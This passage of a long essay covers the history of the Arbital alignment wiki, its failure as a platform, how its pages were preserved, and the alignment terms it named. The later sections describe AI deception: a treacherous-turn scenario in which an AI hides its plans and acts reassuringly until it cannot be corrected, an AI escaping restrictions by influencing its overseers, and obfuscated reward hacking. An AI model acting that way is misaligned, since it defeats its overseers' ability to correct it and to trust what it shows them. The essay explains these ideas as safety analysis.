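A ban would not require an AGI, so nobody would have to align a powerful system before using it. But governments would have to monitor chips and computing centres for as long as the danger lasted, which resembles the world government that Arbital's page lists as a borderline case. The ban would count as pivotal only if it held until people knew how to build an AGI safely.

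## Why the platform stalled

Arbital changed direction three times in about a year, first to mathematics, then to debate and finally to blogging. None of these changes brought in many writers. *Arbital postmortem* (Andreev, 2018) gives the fullest account of what happened. Andreev wrote it from memory and warned that some dates were fuzzy, but Yudkowsky and the two other team members reviewed it before he published it.

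### A year of building for one user

When Andreev began work in January 2015, he expected to code for a few months before showing people a minimum viable product, the simplest version that could test whether anyone wanted it. Around April he showed some people what he had, but there was little to look at, so he mostly had to explain the idea. They said it seemed interesting but perhaps not for them. The launch date kept slipping as he learned how much Yudkowsky wanted to build.

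Andreev wanted to build something small and get feedback, but Yudkowsky argued that users could not give useful feedback until they had used the product, and that Arbital first had to become the best tool for some particular job. He said he could bring in users once it was ready. Andreev later thought that detailed drawings of the screens would have been the right compromise. They would have taken a month or two, but he never made them because the product itself always seemed to be a month or two from completion.

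Andreev also built features for users Arbital didn't have. One was a question-and-answer system, which he could hardly test because almost nobody was there to ask questions. Another let people run a private version of Arbital at their own web address. He estimated that better priorities would have sped up development by about 25%. Greg Schwartz, a designer who helped him simplify the interface in late 2015, often urged him to drop features. Andreev came to think that Schwartz had been wrong about some details but right that Arbital had too many parts nobody used.

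MIRI's researchers got access to the alpha version, which Andreev calls a private beta, at the end of 2015. Many months passed before anyone there other than Yudkowsky started using it. Andreev later wished he had switched to finding users at that point. For example, he could have tried to move the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to Arbital, which would have brought in people who already wrote about alignment.

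### The turn to mathematics

Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around April 2016, and the team made mathematics its main subject. The founders doubted that a site about AI safety alone would be credible enough, and they hoped that building a respected mathematics site would make its AI safety writing more credible.

Mathematics was also unlikely to start arguments. That summer, Eric Bruylant, who worked part-time on building Arbital's community, set out the rules in *Arbital scope* (Bruylant, 2016). They excluded even applied mathematics and the history of mathematics for the time being, because these were more likely to cause controversy. People could draft pages on subjects such as economics, but those drafts would not appear in other people's searches.

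The team's showcase was a guide to Bayes' rule. Yudkowsky wrote most of it, though the index of Arbital pages credits some of the Bayes pages to Soares. The team revised it over a few months, adjusting features and trying to keep readers from leaving partway through. Many people read and loved it, but Andreev could not tell whether they liked Arbital's format or just Yudkowsky's writing. Soares also wrote an introductory guide to logarithms. The team hoped to publish guides like these regularly, but few people could write that well, and fewer had time to do it without pay.

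The Arbital team invited writers, held a writing party and ran a chat channel, where Bruylant helped build a small community. At its height, about a dozen people regularly wrote a few pages a week. Andreev recalled 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom arrived through a redirect from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem.

The shortage of pages also made the software harder to design. The team had only about 30 pages for testing the reading paths that the requisites system produced. Yudkowsky was never satisfied with the results, and Andreev thought they should have settled much sooner for a version that was good enough.

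In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors. A few knew Andreev, but most invested because of Yudkowsky.

### What the decision meant for alignment

Yudkowsky kept writing about alignment, and some of his pages date from 2017. But the programmers and volunteers were now mostly working on a subject where Arbital had strong competitors. When Andreev described the site that August, he named Wikipedia, MathOverflow and Wolfram MathWorld as references that already worked well, though he thought they were hard to learn from. Alignment had no reference site, and it gained little from the requisites system, one of the largest features of the period.

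By January 2018 Andreev had decided that an alignment site no longer needed a more respectable subject beside it, because AI safety and MIRI's research had become more accepted. He wrote that if he worked in this area again, he would return to the original idea of an explanation site for Yudkowsky and others who wanted to write about AI safety. He added that the real bottleneck was probably good content and people to read it.

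The decision may still have been right in 2016, since he reversed it because the field had changed. Andreev was also explicitly trying to build a for-profit consumer business, and in 2016 a site for AI safety researchers would have had a very small market. But the plan made success harder, because the mathematics site had to become popular before its reputation could help the alignment pages, and it never did.

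### The turn to debate

Around August 2016, the team decided things were not going well. They relied on Yudkowsky to choose and design features, but he was not in the office every day, so they often had to wait for him. When they tried to do something their own way, he frequently overruled them. Andreev thought the team often had a good case, though he says Yudkowsky always had a decent reason too. The three of them decided to run the project themselves and consult Yudkowsky only occasionally.

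The team took about a month to give up on mathematics and decide to skip ahead to debate, the second stage of the founders' original plan. People would blog on Arbital and create separate pages for their claims, where readers could vote on them. The team aimed this version at the rationalist community around LessWrong and related blogs. One of Andreev's favourite results was a page of predictions from the blog *Slate Star Codex*.

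As LessWrong declined, its former users discussed where to go next. In *Arbital as single conversational locus* (2016), Andreev and Bruylant proposed Arbital, which they imagined as a combination of Reddit, Wikipedia, StackExchange and the core of Facebook. Their best guess was that LessWrong would eventually become an archive and Arbital would officially replace it. They had enough money for at least a year of experiments and planned to work out how to earn more once the site had many users.

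In January, Andreev had written that only a basic comment system existed and that the other debate features were yet to come. The new community was a closed beta that would accept a few people at a time. The team worried about "Eternal September", an old internet term for newcomers arriving faster than a community can teach them its standards.

### The split and Arbital 2.0

At the beginning of 2017 Andreev burned out and spent a month playing video games. When he came back, he no longer believed in the debate platform. He had concluded that hardly anyone would work for better online discussion, even though almost everyone wanted it. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue, but after a long discussion that Anna Salamon, a company adviser, helped mediate, they left and Andreev went on alone.

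His new plan, Arbital 2.0, was a blogging platform that he described as "Tumblr for mathematicians". Each user could run several channels, so a reader could follow someone's posts about AI without receiving the ones about scuba diving. He chose mathematicians because existing blogging software handled formulas poorly. He emailed more than 100 mathematics bloggers and received many enthusiastic replies.

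This version was built around something people already did. Andreev hoped to add explanation and debate once enough people were using it, but readers of *What's up with Arbital?* doubted he would ever get that far. One pointed to Medium, a blogging company that had grown large but, in this reader's view, had lost all its original aims.

Nobody found out whether the plan would work. From the summer of 2017 Andreev found it very hard to code, though he still believed in the idea intellectually. He kept trying for the rest of the year, then admitted the project did not have enough momentum. He estimated that the software was 70% complete. When he published his account on 30 January 2018, he was closing the company and handing its software to MIRI.

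### Too few people willing to write

Andreev's main explanation was that people liked the idea of Arbital much more than they liked writing for it. Many said they wanted a site with intuitive explanations of mathematics, but almost none spent time creating any. People were also excited about a platform for debate, and it took him a while to realize that they imagined someone else doing the writing. He compared the problem to gravity and did not blame them, since he didn't want to do the writing either.

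The record supports his claim about mathematics. Even with invitations, events and a friendly community, the site had only a dozen regular writers. He estimated that a good explanation of three to five pages might take ten hours to write, which is a lot of time for a volunteer.

However, people do write for free elsewhere. In 2016 the team asked one person, evidently Qiaochu Yuan, for mathematics articles, and he explained in the comments on *Arbital postmortem* why he had contributed only a few small edits. He found writing on Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, almost too addictive. Someone there had already chosen the topic, he could see what confused them, and they often thanked him afterwards, whereas an article for Arbital would have had no particular reader.

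He also disliked short linked pages. If he wrote a few pages in a series, his explanations would depend on other people's pages, which he had not checked and might have written differently. If he wrote the whole series, he would have to remember at each step what the reader already knew, for many possible readers at once. He said he would have found it easier to explain logarithms to Alice, then Bob, then Charlie.

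Andreev replied that this made it even clearer how hard it was to write explanations collaboratively. That difficulty seems a better diagnosis than laziness, because the same person was happy to write about the same subject on another site. It also helps explain why the format suited Yudkowsky, who did not have to fit his alignment pages around anyone else's.

By early 2018, LessWrong had active discussions again on a new platform. Andreev was pleasantly surprised and accepted that this counted somewhat against his view of the community. He still thought most people would not do the extra work of building detailed arguments together, especially without their names attached.

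The team could also have paid writers. One commenter suggested buying a first batch of articles in the hope that volunteers would add more. Andreev said they had considered payment but it would not scale. This is true of a complete encyclopedia, but a first batch need not have cost much. At ten hours per explanation and an assumed rate of $30 an hour, a tenth of the money raised in August 2016 would have paid for 100 explanations. By comparison, the team had been trying to design its requisites system with about 30 pages.

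### Building before finding users

Several commenters thought that Andreev could have discovered the shortage of writers much earlier. One, who had experience of startups, suggested three tests that needed little or no new software:

- Ask people to write articles before building a platform for them.
- Put one of Yudkowsky's explanations on a simple website with Arbital's reading features but no editing tools, which might take a week.
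- Publish one guide and count how many readers sign up for more.

The first of these would have been the most useful, as long as it asked for finished articles. Asking people whether they would write might have produced the same false encouragement the team kept receiving. The lukewarm response of April 2015 was an ambiguous warning. Andreev thought people had failed to see the full design, which depended on many parts working together.

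He later thought Arbital should have pursued any users it could get, even if they did not fit the plan. Writers wanted readers, and readers wanted good articles, so the site needed both at once. He thought the best solution would have been to attract bloggers who would bring their own readers, but nobody on the team had experience recruiting users or much enjoyed it.

The same commenter noticed that Andreev's account left out how the company would make money. Andreev replied that they had planned to make a lot, but that there were too many steps between what they were building and any income. The lack of income probably did not cause the shortage of writers, since the debate team still had at least a year's funding when it split up. But it meant the company had no paying customers to show it which features mattered.

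This explanation fits the dates well. Andreev spent most of a year building before anyone at MIRI had access, and many more months passed before Yudkowsky's colleagues used the site. With earlier tests, the team might have learned that it needed a different product before spending two years on this one, though the tests would not have made people more willing to write long explanations.

### Dependence on one designer

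Yudkowsky designed Arbital and was its only serious user for a long time. Andreev accepted this at first, because a product built for one person can succeed if that person uses it heavily and resembles later users. But Yudkowsky did not use many of the features he asked for, and few people write explanations as long and complicated as his. Andreev thought college textbook authors were probably the most similar group.

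He admired Yudkowsky's overall vision and often found that a confusing feature made sense once it was working. But he joked that they would end up with a website only one person in the world could use. He came to believe that someone running a project should never accept a strategy they don't understand, even if it might be the better one.

Yudkowsky had more influence over Arbital than his formal position suggested. The 2016 proposal by Andreev and Bruylant, under the account names alexei and Eric B, lists him as an adviser. A commenter on Andreev's post asked whether advisers commonly had such extensive control over a startup, and the reply was "No."

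Relying on one designer explains why the team built so many features that nobody used and lost time waiting for decisions, but not why the debate platform failed to take off after Yudkowsky stepped back. From the second half of 2016, he no longer ran the product, yet work did not get faster. All three members of the team were now responsible for every decision, and they discussed tiny details at length. They also had no more success than before in finding a large group of contributors.

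### Closed access and little promotion

Readers of Andreev's spring 2017 announcement were puzzled to read that too few people had contributed. Some had thought the site was invitation-only. One had failed to create an account, and another had asked how to help and been told there was a waiting list. By default, even people with accounts could only propose comments, which the page's owner had to approve. Andreev admitted that the team had worried about trolls too early.

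The site was also slow. He warned that the pages listing all the articles on mathematics or alignment could take up to 30 seconds to load. One reader described a nearly blank screen for ten seconds, then an unresponsive browser for another ten. Another reader wanted to comment on an Arbital post that Rogstad or Bruylant had shared on Facebook, but found no text box on Arbital and replied on Facebook instead.

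This explanation works less well for mathematics than for debate. During the mathematics period, anyone who logged in could create a page, though it stayed unlisted until its author submitted it and other contributors approved it, according to *Author's guide to Arbital* (Andreev, 2016). The guide also told newcomers that the front page had a list of missing articles, but one reader followed the link and couldn't find it. The shortage of mathematics writers therefore began while the site was fairly open. The debate platform deliberately admitted people slowly, so its small numbers are weak evidence of how many would have joined.

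Yudkowsky had already written the alignment pages, so promoting them to readers mattered more than giving new authors access. One commenter searched LessWrong for links to Arbital and found some on its wiki but none in its posts. Another replied that one of his own posts had such a link, but said he had discovered Yudkowsky's Arbital writing only by accident. A third thought Yudkowsky could have had ten or a hundred times as many readers by sharing one of the best pages on Facebook each month.

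This third commenter believed that Yudkowsky was deliberately waiting until the product was finished. That fits what Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion, that he had not expected any version the team actually built to attract lots of users and had told the team so. Waiting had a clear drawback and a much less obvious benefit for reference pages that people could already read and link to, though it may have made sense for a product whose first impression mattered.

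### Weak rewards for contributors

Several commenters asked why Wikipedia had succeeded when it also asks people to write without pay and usually without much personal credit. One of the first registered users of the Czech Wikipedia answered that dedicated volunteers wrote most of Wikipedia, and he called the popular picture of random visitors pressing the edit button "complete nonsense". He had helped build the Czech community, and much of his early work was on its norms, procedures and ways of settling disputes. He said that volunteers received feedback, saw other people improve their work, and could gain responsibility and real power within the community. He saw almost no planning for this kind of community in Andreev's account.

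Andreev agreed with the general point but said that Bruylant, who had worked with the Wikipedia community, had done some of this part-time. He also thought Wikipedia had an easier task, because someone can add a fact or start a short article there in a few minutes, whereas an Arbital page had to teach the reader something. Another commenter, who had contributed to Wikipedia in its early days, mostly about video games, recalled that its citation standards were much lower then.

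A third comparison was with Citizendium, an online encyclopedia that tried to compete with Wikipedia and failed. A former participant thought the main difference was that Wikipedia made it easy for anybody to get involved. Like Stack Overflow, the programming site that Math StackExchange is modelled on, Wikipedia gave newcomers a small task they could finish quickly.

One commenter suggested that Arbital had no good answer to the problem of incentives. Yudkowsky replied that he had designed a solution from the start ("I'm not stupid") but that the team had not implemented it in time. He did not describe the solution in his reply. The founders planned to build ratings and karma last, and the team built likes but never built most of the rest of that system.

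Another commenter found this order curious, and it does look like a mistake, because the first stage needed volunteers to write explanations but the features meant to reward them came near the end. But votes and karma mean little on a site with a dozen writers and few readers. A karma system also could not have supplied people with questions, and the pleasure Yuan described came largely from helping a particular person who had asked one.

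### The untested 85%

Andreev estimated that a complete specification of what the team had built would run to about 200 pages, and that this was perhaps 15% of the full design. He agreed with a commenter that there was a good case that nobody had fully tried Yudkowsky's idea. But he thought nobody else could try it, because only Yudkowsky knew the exact design.

A former Arbital employee, evidently Oliver Habryka, said that Yudkowsky's written material, including a 55-page document, and several long conversations had not been enough for anyone to learn to think about the product as Yudkowsky did. People who tried still quickly proposed ideas he considered very bad. The team had looked for a full-time colleague who thought like him but had not found one.

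The size of the design was also a problem. Andreev says they followed Yudkowsky's vision directly for about a year and a half. If they completed 15% of it in that time, all of it would have taken ten years at the same rate. Three programmers would have been faster than Andreev alone in 2015, but the remaining parts included the rating system and the debate tools, which the founders expected to be harder than explanations.

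Arbital's failure is therefore fairly good evidence against asking volunteers to write long, linked explanations for a site with few readers. It is much weaker evidence about whether the rewards the team never built would have attracted more volunteers, or whether a large community would have used Arbital to keep its arguments in one place. The team also never tested an openly promoted site about AI safety alone, the plan Andreev later said he would go back to. That plan needed much less new software than the others because Yudkowsky was already writing the pages on Arbital.

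## How the pages were preserved

Arbital's pages were still online when Andreev closed the company in early 2018. He wrote in *Arbital postmortem* that all the software and intellectual property would go to MIRI. He expected Arbital to become open source because a few people, including one of the investors, had asked for that.

No public release of the code seems to have followed. A release would have helped programmers more than readers, since anyone could still read the pages on the site, but getting a complete copy of the pages was harder. When Patrick Stevens, who had written many of the algebra pages, asked the team for a data dump around 2018, they told him it was too difficult.

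The site then decayed slowly. In September 2019 a user, Anton Chaynikov, proposed two changes to the page describing Arbital, but a later copy has the text of August 2016, so it seems nobody accepted them. Rob Bensinger could still edit the page on pivotal acts in November 2021. At some point the site's search broke, and restrictions in the hosting service made it hard to repair. By February 2025, according to the LessWrong team, people could no longer register or log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all.

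### The volunteer copies

Emma Borhanian, who posted on LessWrong as emmab, found Arbital "unusably slow" and hard to search, and wrote a program to download its pages. This produced a set of ordinary web pages that people could keep on their own computers. Borhanian published two versions, the second by 28 June 2019.

A reader noticed that the first version lacked Yudkowsky's dialogue on Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction that AIXI uses. The second version included the dialogue and other missing pages. emmab also repaired the formulas, linked the pages to one another and included a few interactive demonstrations.

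Borhanian also shared the program, but first added a line that stopped it from fetching anything from arbital.com. Anyone who ran it would rebuild the pages from saved data, without adding load to a slow site. For the same reason, Borhanian at first kept the program off GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and uploaded it there after learning which licence Arbital used. The GitHub project contains only the program that copied the pages, though it is easy to mistake for Arbital's own software.

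The copy on GitHub includes Chaynikov's proposals of 23 September 2019, so Borhanian must have updated it after announcing the second version. It contains data about the pages as well as their text. The record for Andreev's page about Arbital, for example, gives the names of the 25 people who liked it, the number of views (2,591) and a dated log of changes, but not the text of earlier versions. Nobody can comment or vote on the copied pages.

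A mirror at obormot.net let people read Borhanian's copy online without downloading it. The mirror includes Arbital's indexes, though with some damage. In the *By Likes* index, one blog post is described as discussing "the following claims", but three codes, such as "6th", appear where the claims should be, so readers can't tell from the index what the claims were.

GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong and the EA Forum, also offers Arbital's pages, with a focus on speed. In the comments on LessWrong's 2025 announcement, one reader recommended it because it had none of the original site's delays. A commenter who had evidently worked on the import replied that it had been a very good resource to link to. However, GreaterWrong's version lacked the controls for choosing between lenses, the probability votes on claims and many smaller features.

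One commenter on Borhanian's first version thought Arbital's special features had made its writing at most about 30% more valuable than it would have been on an existing site. The copies are a rough test of this, since they have the writing without most of the features, and people still found them useful. That is fair evidence about the alignment pages, which made little use of the features, but weaker evidence about the guide to Bayes' rule, which Yudkowsky and the team had built around them.

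### The import of February 2025

The LessWrong team announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, on 20 February 2025, that it had worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages to LessWrong. The team preferred this to keeping the old site running. It had redesigned LessWrong's own wiki pages a few weeks earlier, partly to find any bugs before the Arbital pages arrived.

The import brought back some features for all of LessWrong's wiki pages and left others as they had been on Arbital:

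| Feature | On LessWrong after the import |
|---|---|
| Lenses | Authors can add new ones, and readers can link directly to a particular tab |
| Summaries | Authors can write one or more for the preview that appears over a link |
| Red links | Authors create one by linking to a wiki page that does not exist yet |
| Claims | Readers can again give probabilities, as in an older LessWrong feature that was nearly identical |
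| Likes | They are public and affect the order of pages, but not anyone's karma |
| Paths, requisites, page speeds and relationships | Imported pages display them in a limited form, but authors cannot use them on new pages |

Andreev had more or less predicted this division. When a reader asked in early 2018 which features LessWrong could adopt, he evidently answered that he missed summaries and claims most. He expected nearly everything to be easy to separate from the rest of Arbital, except the system that ordered pages by their requisites. Seven years later, LessWrong had rebuilt summaries and claims, but authors still could not use requisites or paths on new pages.

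LessWrong also gave lenses a new purpose. On Arbital, a lens usually explained a subject to a different kind of reader. In the comments, someone evidently on the LessWrong team said lenses solve the central problem of any wiki, which is deciding what edits to accept. A person who thinks they could write a much better page has to do a lot of work, and the earlier author will probably want the old text back. With lenses, the newcomer can write a competing version and leave the original alone. LessWrong sorts the tabs by likes, so the better version can appear first.

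This protects a page written in one person's voice, as most of the alignment pages are, but it depends on enough readers comparing the versions and liking the one they prefer. At the time of the announcement, much of the ranking on LessWrong's index of concepts came from two people who had gone through the pages and liked the ones they thought deserved attention. One commenter complained that "Rationality Quotes", a label attached to 136 posts, was hard to find because nobody had liked it. One of the two replied that they hadn't thought of it as a page to promote, and that anyone who disagreed could like it.

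The import introduced some errors. A reader found mistakes in the article on category theory, a branch of mathematics, and suspected that the import program had dropped the "s" from "terminal objects" when it handled a link. Readers also found it awkward to discuss the pages. When one pressed the comment button to dispute an argument about instrumental goals, an invitation to ask questions and propose changes to the page replaced the article on the screen.

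The team also planned to redirect arbital.com links to the corresponding pages on LessWrong. They first needed Yudkowsky's approval, which might require further changes to how the pages looked and worked. They had no fixed date but hoped to do it within a few weeks. With the redirect, old links in essays and papers would work, but they would open the current text of each page, which might differ from what the author had cited.

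### The reading list

The team also published a guide to the imported pages, *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, which lists 38 entries in two tiers of 19. The team describes the first tier as a good reading experience, and the second as equally careful work that is less accessible or of less general interest.

The team picked about twenty pages it found most engaging and valuable, then ordered them using its own taste and the opinions of test readers it paid to review the choices. It tried to put the most appealing pages first, as long as someone who started at the top would never lack a major prerequisite. The team stated that neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI had endorsed the selection or the order.

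The first tier begins with "AI safety mindset", followed by instrumental convergence. It ends with three pages on subjects other than alignment: the guide to Bayes' rule, an essay on probability and scientific virtues, and an introduction to economics for AI researchers worried about unemployment. The second tier begins with three mathematics pages, and most of the rest are about alignment.

The order does not quite follow the rule about prerequisites, because "Hard problem of corrigibility" is fifth, ten places before "Corrigibility", the page that introduces the idea. The list also describes utility indifference as a proposed solution to the hard problem, although that method only tries to remove an AI's reasons to interfere with a button.

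The list's largest omission is "Task-directed AGI", the page on why developers might want to build an AI for limited jobs. The list does include the related pages "Mild optimization", "Corrigibility" and "Pivotal Act" in its first tier, and "Edge instantiation" at number 30. "Advanced agent properties" appears twice, at numbers 13 and 24, with different descriptions.

*Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* is also a wiki page, so its contents can change. The post is a fixed copy, so it is better to cite for what the team chose in February 2025.

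### Finding the wording of 2016

The imported articles can change too. The LessWrong team invited people to edit them, especially the stubs and other unfinished pages, and said it would hold changes to the best ones to a substantially higher standard. People can therefore finish Arbital's drafts, but a quotation from LessWrong today may not be what Yudkowsky wrote in 2016. Which version is quoted can matter a lot, as the 2021 change to the definition of "pivotal act" shows.

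No single copy solves the problem. Borhanian's has dates for edits but only one version of each text. LessWrong has the text of older revisions, but its history of the page on task-directed AGI, at least, has no dates. Together, they allow a reader to work out what a page contained on a given day:

1. Find the page in Borhanian's copy, under the title it had in 2019. The index on obormot.net, for instance, lists "Pivotal event" and not "Pivotal act".
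2. Open the page's raw data and look for "editCreatedAt", the date of the version that Borhanian copied. If this is earlier than the day in question, the copy has the right text.
3. If it is later, use the log of changes to find the last edit before that day. The log gives its number, its date and the person who made it.
4. Look for that revision in LessWrong's edit history, which also covers changes to summaries and lenses. If the revisions there have no dates, count them against the log, or look for a dated comment that quotes the page, as Christiano's did with the definition of a genie.

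Andreev began the page about Arbital itself on 30 March 2015, but the text in Borhanian's copy is the 33rd edit, from 8 August 2016. It describes Arbital as a platform for mathematical explanations. Dating this text by the page's creation would make it seem that Andreev announced the turn to mathematics about a year before it happened.

The list of creators in a page's raw data is not enough to show who wrote a particular sentence. The list for this page has eight people, including Chaynikov, who appears in the log only as the author of the two proposals from 2019.

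A citation should give the title the page had at the time, the edit number and date if known, and the copy the reader used. For this page, that would be "Arbital", edit 33, 8 August 2016, from Borhanian's copy on GitHub. If a page has no dated revision, the citation should at least give the day the reader saw it.

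## Which Arbital terms entered the field's vocabulary

Most of the famous terms on Arbital's alignment pages are older than the site. In *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, the LessWrong team lists instrumental convergence and corrigibility among the well-known ideas, and calls epistemic and instrumental efficiency lesser known and pivotal act misunderstood. Instrumental convergence and corrigibility were in print before Arbital opened at the end of 2015, while efficiency and pivotal act apparently got their names on the site.

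### Terms older than Arbital

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence in a 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will", and *Superintelligence* made them widely known in 2014. "Coherent extrapolated volition" is Yudkowsky's 2004 term for his proposal that a very well-aligned AI should do what people would want if they knew what the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and understood themselves.

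"Mindcrime" also comes from *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom writes it as two words. It means harm to conscious beings that exist inside a computation. An AI trying to predict a person might build a model so detailed that it was itself a person, and might then make that person suffer or delete them. Arbital had a related page on "nonperson predicates", which are tests for identifying computations that are definitely not people, so that an AI could safely run them. Yudkowsky had proposed these in 2008. People now more often write about "AI welfare", a wider subject that includes the interests of the AI system itself.

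The term "corrigibility" comes from MIRI's 2015 paper, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 still start from the requirements in it. This suggests that later researchers took the idea more from the paper than from Arbital's pages.

### Terms named on Arbital

"Edge instantiation" and "nearest unblocked strategy" describe problems that researchers now study under other names. METR's 2025 tests were about "reward hacking", a term that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" helped popularize in 2016, and Carey's paper on quantilizers has "specification gaming" in its title. When OpenAI's model stopped writing down its plans to cheat but kept cheating, the researchers called this behavior "obfuscated reward hacking".

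The newer terms are easier to apply to an experiment, because a researcher can see when a model has exploited a score. But they leave out part of what Yudkowsky meant by edge instantiation. He predicted that the highest-scoring solution will usually be a strange one, even if no existing system can find it.

The term "Goodhart's Curse" has partly survived. Scott Garrabrant, whose objection appears on the Arbital page, published a classification of Goodhart effects on LessWrong in 2017. His "regressional" type is the closest to Yudkowsky's curse, since it occurs when selecting for a high score also selects for a lucky error. Thomas and Kwa later studied the same problem, but their titles use "Goodhart" without "curse".

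Arbital's term for unintended optimizers that might arise inside an AI was "daemons". In 2019, "Risks from Learned Optimization", by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, introduced "mesa-optimizer" for a learned model that is itself an optimizer, and most people now use that term instead.

The diamond maximizer has lasted longer as a problem. In 2022, Alexander Turner addressed it in "A shot at the diamond-alignment problem", which describes how fairly simple training methods might produce an AI that makes a lot of diamonds.

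Epistemic and instrumental efficiency deserved more attention than they got. Both are attempts to replace the vague phrase "smarter than you" with something more exact. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict which way its estimates will be wrong. If X is the true value and X̂ is the agent's estimate, then

E[X − X̂ | everything you know] = 0

An efficient agent can still make mistakes. Suppose an agent estimates that a house will sell for $300,000, and it sells for $330,000. The agent may still be efficient relative to you if you had no way of knowing beforehand that its estimate was too low. But if you know that it always forgets to count the garage, you can improve on its estimate, so it is not efficient.

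An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you cannot find a better way to achieve its goals than the one it chooses:

E[U | its policy] ≥ E[U | any policy you can think of]

When a strong chess program makes a move that looks bad to a beginner, the beginner should assume the move is good for a reason they missed. The same program may not be efficient relative to a stronger one, and we can't infer from its skill at chess how well it would keep accounts.

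The concept of instrumental efficiency is useful for checking plans that depend on an AI overlooking something. If designers can see that an AI meant to produce smiles would get more of them by drugging people, they should not expect an instrumentally efficient AI to miss that option.

The concept of efficiency also helps answer whether a corporation is already a superintelligence, the subject of another Arbital page. A large company can design a computer chip that no single employee could. But employees can often predict that a project will be late, or think of a cheaper way to do it, so the company is not efficient relative to its own staff.

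The term never became common. In the comments on the 2025 reading list, the person who featured it on LessWrong wrote that the concept was new to them but seemed useful for thinking about increasingly powerful AI. If someone that close to the site had not come across the idea, probably few machine-learning researchers had.

| Term | Earliest use found | Who carried it further | Recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
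| Orthogonality thesis | Bostrom, 2012 | Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* | Still the usual name |
| Mindcrime | Bostrom, 2014 | Yudkowsky | Uncommon; "AI welfare" covers a wider subject |
| Corrigibility | MIRI, 2014 | Soares, Christiano and others | Still the usual name, including in papers of 2025 and 2026 |
| Pivotal act | Arbital, 2015 | MIRI's dialogues of 2021 | Mostly in online debates |
| Edge instantiation | Arbital, by March 2016 | No obvious successor | Usually "reward hacking" or "specification gaming" |
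| Nearest unblocked strategy | Arbital | No obvious successor | "Obfuscated reward hacking" for one kind of case |
| Goodhart's Curse | Arbital | Garrabrant, Thomas and Kwa | Usually just "Goodhart" |
| Epistemic and instrumental efficiency | Arbital | No obvious successor | Uncommon |
| Daemon | Arbital | Hubinger and colleagues | "Mesa-optimizer" |
| Context disaster | Arbital, probably around 2016 | No obvious successor | "Misgeneralization" |

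### Context disaster

Arbital's *Context disaster* includes a request for readers to suggest a better short phrase, so the name was not meant to be permanent. The page uses 1 January 2017 as its example of a date dividing the past from the future, so Yudkowsky probably wrote that passage around the end of 2016.

A context disaster happens when an AI behaves well during development but does harm once it becomes more capable or gains more options. The idea is a reply to what the philosopher John Danaher called the "safety test objection", which holds that rigorously testing an AI in a restricted environment before release should ensure that it is friendly.

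Yudkowsky compared testing an AI to drawing balls from a barrel. If the draws are random and independent, the balls already drawn from Barrel A give some statistical guarantee about the next ones from Barrel A, but none about Barrel B. A weak AI in a laboratory is like Barrel A, and a much more capable AI in the outside world is like Barrel B. The barrels may still be similar, so the tests could be informative. Yudkowsky asked how shocked we should be, on a scale from 1 to 10, if the good behaviour did not carry over. He wrote that people who expect alignment to be difficult would answer about 1.

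The safety test could also fail for simpler reasons:

- The leading project might not be careful enough to carry it out.
- Developers might be unable to build any AI that passes, and so lower their standards.
- The AI might escape the restrictions by influencing the people who observe it, or become capable sooner than they expected.
- It might modify itself before it understood the consequences, and lose the properties that made it safe.

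A context disaster can happen even if developers avoid all of these problems. The AI passes a proper test and keeps choosing its actions in the same way, but doing so now leads to a bad outcome.

Arbital gives three main causes. The first, "more possibilities, more problems", covers the smile machine, which makes people happy until it can make something that scores higher. More options can also undo the programmers' repairs and worsen Goodhart's Curse.

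The second cause is the treacherous turn. In Yudkowsky's story, the smile machine discovers that it can produce smiles by tickling people, and the programmers edit its goals to stop it. Later it works out that giving people heroin would score much higher. Because of the earlier edit, it expects that the programmers would edit its goals again, so it gives nobody heroin and behaves as reassuringly as it can until they can no longer change it.

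Yudkowsky called the third cause "revving into the red", meaning that some part of the AI behaves strangely once the AI thinks harder. For example, an AI might favour simple hypotheses but place no limit on how much it can care about an outcome. It acts sensibly at first, while it considers only ordinary possibilities. Then it considers a hypothesis that takes 1,000 more bits to describe, which makes it about 10³⁰¹ times less probable. But those bits are enough to describe a world in which 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ lives are at stake. The probability multiplied by the number of lives is still enormous, so very improbable worlds start to determine what the AI does. This problem is known as Pascal's Mugging.

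More computing power alone can cause new problems. An AI's models of people might become detailed enough to be conscious, which would make mindcrime possible, or its internal processes might become capable enough to try to take control of the AI.

Yudkowsky also showed how the first two causes differ mathematically. Let V be how much people value an outcome, with 0 for never running the AI at all. Let π₁ be the policy the AI chooses from its early, narrow options, and π₂ the one it chooses later from a wider range:

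| | Programmers' early estimate of V under π₁ | AI's early estimate of V under π₁ | AI's later estimate of V under π₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| More possibilities | Above 0 | Above 0 | Below 0 |
| Treacherous turn | Above 0 | Below 0 | Below 0 |

When a failure comes from new possibilities opening up, everyone, including the AI, is wrong about the future, whereas in a treacherous turn the AI already knows that things will end badly for people. A more detailed version of the formula adds that the AI expects good results in the short term, which is why the tests look reassuring.

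Danaher worried that this argument had "profound epistemic costs", because it seemed to imply that no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky accepted this for one kind of evidence, the short-term results of the AI's outward behaviour. He imagined a stranger who promises you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. Asking the stranger for five-dollar bills on Tuesday would not help you judge his honesty, because an honest person and a con man would both hand them over. If you thought the odds were nine to one that he was honest, you should still think so after he gave you twenty bills.

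Developers might also gather evidence by recording an AI's thoughts from the beginning, which would capture its first intention to hide them. OpenAI's experiment with penalized reasoning supports this idea but also shows how fragile such a record is.

Danaher later compared the worry to sceptical theism, the view that a benevolent God might have reasons people can't understand for allowing apparent evils such as malaria. Yudkowsky replied that a con man has an obvious reason to appear trustworthy, whereas explanations of why a benevolent being would create malaria are strained. I think this reply is good when the AI in question has long-term goals and understands its developers. If an AI lacks either, its behaviour in tests is better evidence of how it will behave later, though the other two causes of context disaster still apply.

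### Whether "misgeneralization" means the same thing

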